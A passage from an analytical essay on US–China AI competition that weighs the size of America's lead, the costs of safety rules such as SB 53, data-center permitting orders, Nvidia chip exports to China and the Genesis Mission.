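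The writer Dan Wang may be the clearest example of holding both positions. In a letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, he says he is skeptical of the decisive strategic advantage but not of AI. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. He still wants America to come out ahead, and recommends more electricity, a revived manufacturing base and companies that know how to use AI. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reported a similar argument by two analysts, who wanted America to invest at least as much in adoption as in AGI.

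Ding's theory fits the adoption race much better than it fits Krishnan's contest for market share. If a Brazilian factory becomes more productive by using the American AI stack, American companies earn revenue, but Brazil gets the productivity gain. Someone who measures victory by sales abroad needs a separate reason to think those sales bring lasting power.

### Whether interchangeable models leave anything to win

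Marcus doubts there is such a reason, because he thinks the leading language models are nearly interchangeable. Buyers of interchangeable products tend to choose the cheapest, so sellers have to cut prices and nobody keeps a decisive advantage for long. This objection applies to Sacks because he cited the same convergence among models as evidence against a takeoff. Wang notes that Chinese open-weight models already have customers abroad, including some American technology companies.

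The usual reply is that chips and cloud platforms are harder to replace than models. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on American chips and a Chinese supplier offers equally good ones for 20% less. The company would save $2 million a year by switching, but it would have to spend $5 million rewriting and testing its software. Recovering that money would take two and a half years, and by then the chips might be due for replacement anyway, so the company will probably keep buying American chips.

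At a 50% discount, the company would recover the cost in one year and be much more likely to leave. Lock-in therefore protects a supplier against rivals that are slightly cheaper or better, but less against heavily subsidized ones. It gives hardly any protection with customers who have not yet bought from anyone, which is a sensible reason to win new customers early.

Cheap models can help the companies that sell chips, because people find more uses for a model when it costs less to use, and those uses require more chips. Sacks can therefore welcome close competition among models and still want American companies to supply most of the world's computing power.

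America would win a large and fairly durable income this way. It might also gain some political influence, since Washington could threaten to cut off a country that depends on American chips, but each threat would give other buyers a reason to find a second supplier. The reply justifies the market-share race as a commercial goal, but the prize is still smaller than officials suggest when they talk about the balance of power.

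### The policies that fit

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as training workers, teaching people how AI works, publishing government data and making the power grid more reliable. Promoting exports also fits this view, since the case for selling a useful product abroad doesn't depend on a theory of AGI. An administration that built power plants, trained workers and promoted American AI overseas would be acting much as this view recommends.

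Wartime urgency fits this view of AI poorly. Suppose the 3% gain in the earlier example arrives over 30 years, at a steady 0.1 percentage points a year. A one-year delay would cost the country 0.1% of output, or $30 billion, every year until it caught up. Avoiding that loss is worth a long, steady program of investment, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a much more desperate effort.

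The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it offers little help to officials worried about war. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that military uses are a concern, but say that classified capabilities and the unusual dynamics of military competition need a separate analysis.

"AI as Normal Technology" questions whether a country gains by lowering safety standards for civilian AI, because accidents mostly hurt people at home. It compares AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, and local fears about safety produced a backlash that badly held the nuclear power industry back. Self-driving cars are a more recent example. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. A handful of companies can't prove that caution helps a company compete, but they are evidence that it doesn't always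 hurt.

Klaassen and McDonald make a similar argument about public trust. In one 2025 survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The real gap could be smaller, since some people in China may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. But the American figure is still low, and people tend to avoid technology they distrust. Klaassen and McDonald want rigorous independent testing so that more people will use AI. RAND counts risk management as one of five AI races between countries, since accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI. The other four are for AGI, military power, adoption and control of the global AI ecosystem.

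Narayanan and Kapoor think AI needs some rules, and they call the choice between regulation and diffusion a false tradeoff. A US law passed in 2000 that made electronic signatures valid helped people trust online commerce, and federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. For AI, they favor mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and transparency requirements. In the Asterisk statement, they went further and agreed with the *AI 2027* team that independent auditors should regularly evaluate frontier systems during and at the end of training.

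They do oppose licenses for building powerful models and bans on open-weight models. They argue that such measures concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society badly prepared if a model leaks. So an official can use their work to argue against requiring government approval before release, but not against requiring audits and incident reports, which are also safety rules.

The journalist Derek Thompson later agreed that AI's economic effects had been normal so far, but he concluded that AI is abnormal because of its risks in hacking and biology. He wrote that he could understand either treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia export powerful chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. By that reasoning, an official who wants chip sales and few restrictions is at least following a recognizable plan.

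Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, but their argument about misuse does not. A hacker can do harm without first reorganizing a company, so the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have used these programs well because they have better access to their own systems.

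That history is encouraging, though the two authors admit that teenagers could take down major websites in the early days of the internet. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and want public money spent on defending them. They call chip export controls a modest measure, but think controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. They also complain that the federal government has taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people who think AI is abnormal also want these measures.

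## Second reconciliation: a narrow lead and costly rules

Sacks also has a defense that doesn't depend on how powerful AI becomes. It is that America is only a few months ahead of China, that safety rules would use up some of those months, and that the harms those rules target are speculative. Someone who believes all this can oppose the rules whether AI turns out to be more like electricity or more like nuclear weapons.

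He made the argument on Fox Business on 8 June 2026: "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He also called AI "the new climate change", meaning that people present it as an imminent catastrophe to justify government intervention, and said there was very little evidence for their claims.

### How far ahead America is

Sacks's estimate of the US lead over China has grown. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he put it at three to six months. He said in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that R1 was roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. That June, he gave the same range and warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation, according to Alper's *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (2025). The White House later clarified that he had meant models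 and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

By his own account, the lead was longer in June 2026 than a year before, although California had passed SB 53 in the meantime. The lead might have grown more without the law, but his figures contain no evidence that regulation had begun to shorten it.

The federal government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publishes more detailed estimates. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

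1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimates a model's ability by finding the values that best fit all the results, then checks when an American model of similar ability came out. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and math. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 was far ahead. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

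DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The estimate depends heavily on which tests are used. GPT-5.5 beat the Chinese model by three percentage points on one set of math problems, but by 34 points on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. The longer estimate is probably more accurate, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and developers can't easily prepare a model for a test they haven't seen.

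The lag also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese model, released in June, comparable to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in hacking. That puts it about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in hacking.

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month American lead, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

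The British and American testing institutes were less impressed by Kimi K3's hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the most capable closed models finished it in six or seven. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so about half the time. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lead in months.

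The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's general ranking also fell, from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released new models.

Epoch instead compares open-weight models with closed ones. It estimates a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, based on GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited this alongside Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and reported that the gap might reach nine. An open-weight lag is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries, because it leaves out any better model that a Chinese company keeps closed.

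Some published gaps are differences in test scores, not in time. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an analysis in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Those 2.3 points could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

Most of the estimates given in months are between three and nine. They cover released models, so the gap between unreleased models could be quite different. Sacks's figure for June 2026 was reasonable, and his claim that the lead is short is the best-supported part of his defense.

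### What the rules cost

Alexander tried to estimate the cost of such rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Dean Ball's proposed federal bill. In his summary, these require the largest companies to publish their safety policies and the document that sets out what their models may do. The companies must also protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if it could.

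Alexander estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test public models, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected safety advocates to request next.

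He thought America had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. If each training run cost 2% more, America could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times. On his assumptions, that would shorten the lead by three to six days.

His assumption about the lead looks too generous. CAISI found a lag of about eight months, less than the one to two years he expected from the difference in computing power. Chinese companies may have made up the difference by copying American methods or using smuggled chips. The 1% is also an informal estimate from conversations. Companies' actual spending under SB 53 would be much better evidence, and it could be above 1%.

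A different calculation avoids having to assume anything about China. As an illustration, suppose that a developer's training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and that rules require a fraction *c* more compute for the same model. The developer then reaches each level of training later by

365 × ln(1 + *c*) / ln(*g*) days

The table shows the result for fivefold growth and for growth of 2.5 times a year. Epoch found that additions to the world's AI computing capacity were growing at roughly the second rate.

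| Extra compute required | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 38 days |
| 100% | 157 days | 276 days |

A developer whose costs are always 10% higher stays 22 days behind where it would otherwise be. The delay doesn't grow each year unless the early loss slows the research that leads to later models. With a lead of eight months, a 1% cost increase is trivial, a 10% increase is noticeable, and a doubling would use up most or all of the lead.

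The calculation leaves out the time spent waiting for regulators. A company can add chips to cover the computing a test requires, but more chips won't make a government office answer sooner. Sacks directed his warning at "an FDA for AI", and the history of drug regulation gives him some support. Abiri cites a study in which the typical review time for new drugs in America fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows, as Abiri argues, that regulators can become faster, but even 9.9 months is longer than the lead Sacks described.

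China is a closer comparison. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators finished a mandatory security assessment. He also says that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies knew what documents to submit. So approval before release can be very slow at first, and China has been willing to accept the delay.

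Sacks's argument is therefore fairly strong against a licensing agency but weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because the duties Alexander describes don't make a company wait for permission to release a model.

### Delaying a release and delaying research

A long review need not delay research by the same amount. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and would normally finish the next on 1 July. The government takes three months to review the first model, so customers get it on 1 April. If the company's researchers can use it during the review, they can still finish the next model around 1 July.

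The company would lose three months of sales, some feedback from users and some of its staff's time. Those losses matter in a contest for market share, but much less in a race to AGI, where the result depends on what the company can build. A rule that also kept employees from using the model before approval would be more serious, because AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, according to METR.

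A later release may also slow competitors. Chinese companies learn from American models partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and they can't distill a model that outsiders can't access. Arbel and Tokson recount that Anthropic identified distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers that involved more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

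Releases also give away ideas. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to improve its answers by reasoning at length beforehand. OpenAI kept the method secret, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release showed everyone that the approach worked at scale. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If Chinese companies needed to see o1 before committing to the approach, delaying o1 by three months might have delayed R1 too and left the lead about the same. But they might have discovered the approach themselves, in which case the delay would have shortened the lead by the full three months.

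### Whether speed buys a lasting lead

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if three things are true. The extra speed must produce a lasting lead, the rules must slow companies down enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first must add more security than rushing out powerful systems takes away.

On the first, Abiri points out that American advantages in money and computing power have not kept Chinese models far behind. In January 2024 the top American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7%. Gaps in scores have the weakness already described, but CAISI's estimate still puts America less than a year ahead. Abiri concludes that officials would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

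Arbel and Tokson reach a similar view in their Lawfare essay. They accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and practical knowledge that is hard to write down. But AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and employees who change jobs, so a company that moves faster may mostly help its rivals catch up.

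This is a problem for Sacks's position. A few months of regulation would hardly matter unless the lead were short, but the benefit of those months is small if China will catch up anyway. He can correctly reply that America has to keep advancing because its rivals will, and that a country six months ahead every year is better off than one that is level. The lead then provides a continuing benefit for as long as America stays ahead, and a rule that delays America by two days reduces this benefit by about 1%.

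With self-improving AI, a small lead might grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson say this could make a lead durable, but they expect hardware and electricity to limit that growth, so competitors would catch up once they also had self-improving systems. METR's findings at Anthropic make the possibility of a durable lead harder to dismiss, though one company's faster progress does not show that its lead will last.

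Abiri's evidence that rules cost little is much weaker. He cites a British program that let financial companies test products under supervision. Companies that successfully completed the testing raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but companies that pass a test are likely to be better than average. He also cites, as early data on AI, a survey in which 57% of institutional investors favored regulatory clarity, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. His best evidence is a review of 58 studies on environmental rules, which found that strict but flexible rules usually raised productivity. Those rules often push companies to waste less fuel or material, though, and a test for dangerous hacking ability may not have a comparable effect.

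Abiri's conclusion that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one is still sensible. Alexander's rough cost estimates support it better than most of Abiri's analogies do.

### What a month is worth without a race to AGI

Months matter most in a race to AGI, so Sacks weakens his own argument when he plays down the chance of a takeoff. "Every month counts" is still true, but it is no longer enough to show that a month matters more than the harm a safety rule could prevent.

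Customer lock-in is the best reason to think short delays could have lasting effects. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued in November compares Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. The report warns that Chinese models could become just as deeply embedded.

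The comparison is partly convincing. A business that has adapted an open-weight model to its own data and built it into a product will not replace it casually. But changing a model doesn't require physical work on a tower, and a company that uses a model over the internet can sometimes switch in an afternoon.

Customers are also more likely to leave over price than over a short delay. The House report attributes the spread of Chinese models to cost, customization and performance near the frontier. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios. If safety rules raised an American company's training costs by 1% and it passed the full increase on to customers, its prices would rise by at most 1%, a very small part of such a gap. Someone worried about lock-in has more reason to support a cheap American open-weight model, which the report also recommends, than to oppose SB 53.

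### Rules as insurance

An official who doubts that AGI is near can still support enormous investment as insurance against being wrong. The same uncertainty can also justify safety rules, because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous.

Whether the rules are worth having as insurance depends on their price. If training GPT-6 costs $50 billion, the middle of Alexander's range, a 1% overhead would cost $500 million. The rules would pay for themselves if they lowered the probability of a $500 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, say from 0.3% to 0.2%. These numbers are only an illustration and leave out the few days of lost progress, but they show that a cheap rule can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly.

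Officials can answer that the two kinds of insurance differ, because a data center earns money even if AI never decides a war, while a safety test is wasted if the model was harmless. This is a good reason to demand rules that are cheap to follow, but it doesn't justify spending nothing on safety, since people buy fire insurance even though their buildings probably won't burn.

Another answer is that the rules might not lower the risk. American tests would not stop a criminal from using a Chinese open-weight model. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop software attacks, and users who run such a model themselves can remove any safeguards it has. American rules would still address accidents inside American companies and misuse of the most capable models, but they would prevent less harm than if every country had them.

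Some safety rules could also help in the race. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft. If this leads them to improve their security, Chinese spies will find it harder to steal the models. He also thinks small rules now could prevent much harsher ones later, because governments tend to overreact after a disaster. The security benefit is plausible but unmeasured, and the claim about preventing harsher rules is mostly a guess about politics.

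Sacks says he is open to evidence of a real problem. That is reasonable, but some of that evidence would come from duties he resists, such as testing models and reporting the results. He also told the same interviewer that Anthropic's Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon", so he did not consider every harm speculative.

### Small firms, growing rules and conflicting laws

Opponents of regulation often worry about small companies, with some reason. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to control risks on Wall Street. Abiri, who generally favors regulation, reports that the act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and that compliance costs rose at 90% of small banks. Many of these banks stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

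Alexander makes a similar complaint about a 2024 Colorado law on AI. The law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess the AI for discrimination every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks some organizations might avoid AI altogether, which would hurt America in the adoption race, where he considers China strongest. He gives no figure for the cost and says it is hard to measure.

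This objection applies much less to rules for frontier developers. A company that can spend billions of dollars on a training run can afford a testing team, and SB 53 does not require a hospital to test its scheduling software for attempts to subvert human control. The objection could become stronger if powerful models get cheaper and the same duties begin to cover small companies.

Alexander concedes that activists start with small requests and then make larger ones. He considers the case where his estimate is ten times too low and there are ten such rules. If each added 10% to the original cost, together they would double it, and the table shows a setback of 157 days at fivefold growth. That would be a serious loss, but it would come from the later rules, which Congress or a state legislature could reject without rejecting the first. Someone who thinks legislators can't stop once they have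 started needs evidence about how legislators behave, not about the size of America's lead.

Conflicting state laws are a more practical concern. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said he worried that "1,200 different AI laws in the states" could make America lose the race, as Bove reported. A company would waste a lot of effort if several states required different tests for the same danger. But his total does not separate rules for frontier developers from laws on other uses of AI. The two main state safety bills that Alexander discusses also have similar requirements.

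Sacks prefers a single national rulebook. Google has also asked for one, and for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. A single rulebook would remove the conflict, but lawmakers would still have to decide what it should require. Ball's proposed bill would also have overridden state safety laws, while imposing much the same duties as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

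## Data centers, chip exports and the Genesis Mission as tests

If every month counts in the race with China, as Sacks said in June 2026, the government should build computing power quickly at home and keep it away from China. The Trump administration built quickly at home, but it also approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Those sales make sense under some views of the race and are close to self-defeating under others.

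A government's actions are usually better evidence of its beliefs than its officials' statements, because policies require money and political support. But a policy is evidence of what officials believe only if people with other beliefs would have chosen differently, and many policies fit several beliefs. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects AI to remain an office tool can both want more power plants.

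### Power and permits at home

Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser, signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). They wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". In the introduction, they expected an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, but did not mention AGI.

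Parts of the plan fit the adoption race. The White House thought the main obstacle was "the limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large organizations. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The causes it listed included distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

The White House also prepared for much more powerful systems. It wanted data centers for secret government work that could withstand the most capable foreign attackers, partly because of what future AI might be able to do. It asked intelligence agencies to study foreign frontier projects, and it wanted the military to have priority access to computing power in a national emergency. An official who thinks AGI is unlikely could still support these modest precautions.

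The White House argued that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. It proposed to exempt ordinary data center construction from full environmental review, open federal land to builders, keep existing power plants running, and speed up the connection of new ones, including nuclear and geothermal plants.

Trump turned part of this into an order the same day. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electricity for AI, about as much as 80,000 American homes use on average. Builders qualify for help if their projects pass that threshold or if they commit at least $500 million. Companies that build the power lines, gas turbines or chips that data centers need can qualify on the same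 terms.

Trump told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, and he told other agencies to speed up environmental reviews. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would not normally trigger such a review by itself. He named no sum and made the effort depend on what Congress appropriates.

The order covers both training, in which a company creates a model, and inference, in which people use it. Companies train bigger models because they expect better ones, so demand for training falls if scaling stops working. But demand for inference depends on how many people use the models and for how much work, so it can keep rising for years after the models stop improving.

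A government racing to build AGI would care most about computing power for training and research, while one that wanted market share or wide adoption would care more about inference. Both can run on largely the same chips, so the order is consistent with every meaning of the race.

Private companies decide most of the spending, which Graylin puts at more than $1 trillion a year in America. According to Epoch's figures, they added about two and a half times as much computing capacity worldwide in 2026 as in 2025.

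If progress slows, companies could end up with far more computing power than they can use. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for training and research and 40 for customers. If models stop improving and the company cuts the 60 to 10, its customers would have to use 2.25 times as much as before to use the 50 spare units. That would take about 14 months if use doubles every year, but almost four and a half years if it grows by 20% a year, and by then many of the chips will be out of date.

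The launch of GPT-5 persuaded many people that AI progress had slowed, but use of OpenAI's models rose substantially afterward, as Mowshowitz pointed out in August 2025. He also argued that companies buying chips to serve customers haven't necessarily given up on AGI, because a profitable product helps pay for research. So a shift in spending toward inference is not good evidence that the companies expect slow progress.

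Demand for chips was still very strong in November 2026. That month Washington issued rules that bar advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that total revenue would not suffer because the company had such a long backlog of orders for its newest chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

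That backlog is weaker evidence than it sounds. It shows that data center builders want chips, but someone who thinks they are overbuilding would expect a backlog too. Better evidence would be how much of the finished capacity paying customers use and what they pay for it.

A fall in demand would also hurt owners of AI chips more than owners of power plants and transmission lines. The chips lose much of their value within a few years, while the plants and lines last for decades and can supply factories or homes. The government mostly offered permits, land and help with the grid, which would cost the public little if AI fell short of expectations, though loans and guarantees could leave taxpayers with some of the losses. This policy makes sense if AI progress brings diminishing returns, and even if progress plateaus, as long as use keeps growing.

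### Selling the American stack

A second Trump order from 23 July 2025 fits the market-share race much more closely than any other. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose packages that cover the whole stack, including applications for particular users such as hospitals or farms. They would name their target countries and the federal help they wanted. Agencies could support the winning packages with loans, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

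Trump said America should lead in frontier AI and get other countries to adopt its technology, so that they would depend less on AI from America's adversaries. He expected AI to shape growth and security "for decades to come", which fits poorly with the idea that the race will end soon.

Slow progress makes this program more attractive, because a country that buys a whole package wants it to last. The package may be out of date before engineers finish installing it if models double in ability every few months, but when progress is slow, the seller can keep the customer for years with minor upgrades. The argument that winning customers early locks them in is also strongest when products change slowly.

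However, the order doesn't support sales to China. Every package must comply with export controls, and the White House listed stricter enforcement of AI chip controls as a goal in the Action Plan.

### Nvidia's chips in China

Even so, the administration let Nvidia sell chips to China. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, with less processing power than its best chips, to comply with Biden's controls. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By September, Axios noted, Beijing had told China's big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

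Nvidia's H200 chip is much more powerful than the H20. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. The government's default had been to refuse export licenses for such sales, but a rule published on 15 January 2026 had officials review each application individually.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for exporting the chips. Independent testers in the United States had to check them, and the government charged a 25% tariff when the chips entered the country on their way to China. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for domestic use.

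Under that limit, China could get one chip for every two that America kept. In June 2025 Sacks had said he wanted a large gap in computing power between the two countries, and a two-to-one ratio fits poorly with that goal. America also had newer chips that the rule did not cover, so its total advantage would have been larger than two to one.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Mast is a Republican, so pressure over these sales came from within the president's own party.

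The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US approved the sales between December 2025 and May 2026, and that they cover chips from both Nvidia and its competitor AMD. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says China's military backs.

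An H200 draws up to 700 watts. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would need about 600 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling. That is six times the threshold for a data center project in Trump's permitting order.

Far fewer chips arrived. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His account covered both Hong Kong and the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

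Beijing was a large part of the reason. In August it let in a limited number of H200s. Each company's American license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express also cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That quarter's sales can't include all 600,000, because $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 per chip, far too little for an advanced AI chip. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

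On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. The US government had issued its rules on foreign data centers the day before. If Chinese companies had to keep most of their H200s abroad, those rules may have blocked their main way of using them.

### What a sale to a rival assumes

Krishnan argued at the Axios summit in September 2025 that chip sales to China take revenue from Huawei, leaving it with less money to improve its own chips. Amodei, who had spoken earlier that afternoon, thought such sales were self-defeating even for someone who wanted market share, because American chips, including older ones, help Chinese companies improve their models.

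Selling chips to China can affect America's lead in computing power and American chips' market share differently. Suppose American companies have ten units of computing power, all using American chips, and Chinese companies have one, made by Huawei. Nvidia then makes an extra unit and sells it to the Chinese companies. If they add it to their existing unit, America's advantage falls from 10:1 to 5:1, while American chips' share of the total rises from 91% to 92%. If they buy it in place of the Huawei unit, America's advantage stays at 10:1 and American chips make up the whole market.

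Krishnan's argument therefore depends on Nvidia's chips replacing Huawei's rather than adding to them. Companies that have fewer chips than they want will probably take both, and requests to ship 3.4 million in about six months suggest that many Chinese companies were in that position. But Beijing would have had less reason to block imports if it thought they did Huawei no harm. Axios suggested that Beijing might have accepted Krishnan's argument. If so, Beijing could defeat his policy by refusing the chips, as it mostly did.

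Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei, arguing that it matters who owns computing power, regardless of who made it. He also said DeepSeek's next model was delayed because Beijing had made the company use Huawei's chips, without success. If he was right about the cause, H200s would have helped DeepSeek.

So few H200 chips reached mainland China in 2026 that the year's events hardly tested either argument. Nobody could observe whether H200 sales would take much revenue from Huawei or do much to improve Chinese models.

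The decision to sell chips is still evidence of what the seller believes. Someone who expected a race to AGI with a rapid takeoff would refuse to sell at almost any price, because the rival's computing power may determine who gets there first, and no amount of revenue would make up for losing. If the seller thinks AGI is far off, it makes sense to sell last year's chips and spend the money on better ones.

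Krishnan doubts that AGI is imminent, which makes the chip sales look fairly safe. His claim that progress is slow therefore supports his case for racing to win market share, and together they form a coherent policy, whether or not it is wise.

An official who cites the balance of power to explain why America must win the AI race has trouble explaining the chip export licenses for four companies that the Pentagon associates with China's army. The official could reply that these companies mostly run shopping sites, search engines and games, or that a chip one generation behind adds little to a weapon. Neither reply does much to address the risk of hacking, because a company could use the same chips for a hacking model as for its other models.

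Axios pointed out another problem with the sales, even as commercial policy. If Krishnan is right that money helps Chinese companies build faster, it should help American companies too, yet the government was taking a share of their export revenue. Nvidia would keep most of the money, so the objection doesn't defeat the policy. But the revenue share also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it might otherwise refuse on security grounds.

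Mowshowitz feared that Washington would make decisions like these because GPT-5's botched launch was persuading officials that AI would not get much better and that they could forget about AGI. He called this a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment", the opposite of the mistake people made in January 2025, when they overreacted to DeepSeek's R1 and concluded that China had caught up. He expected officials to neglect preparations for AGI and to make decisions that would leave the country worse off if it came.

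He accepted that the administration's policy was older than GPT-5 and thought the launch only gave officials a new talking point. The H20 decisions fit his account because the administration reversed itself in July, before GPT-5 came out.

The H200 decision came four months after GPT-5's release, so a false impression of stalled progress could have contributed to it, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Jensen Huang had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. That argument would have been just as attractive if GPT-5 had been a clear success.

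### A Manhattan Project for science

In 2025 Sacks said, "Oppenheimer has left the building," referring to the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He seems to have meant that the time for comparing AI to the bomb was over. On 24 November Trump called for a national effort in AI "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

Trump's words come from his order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). McKenzie (2025) reported that other members of the administration also compared the mission with the Apollo program. Gizmodo quoted Kratsios as calling it the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since Apollo. Trump also ordered the Energy Secretary to coordinate with Sacks on partnerships with companies and other outside groups.

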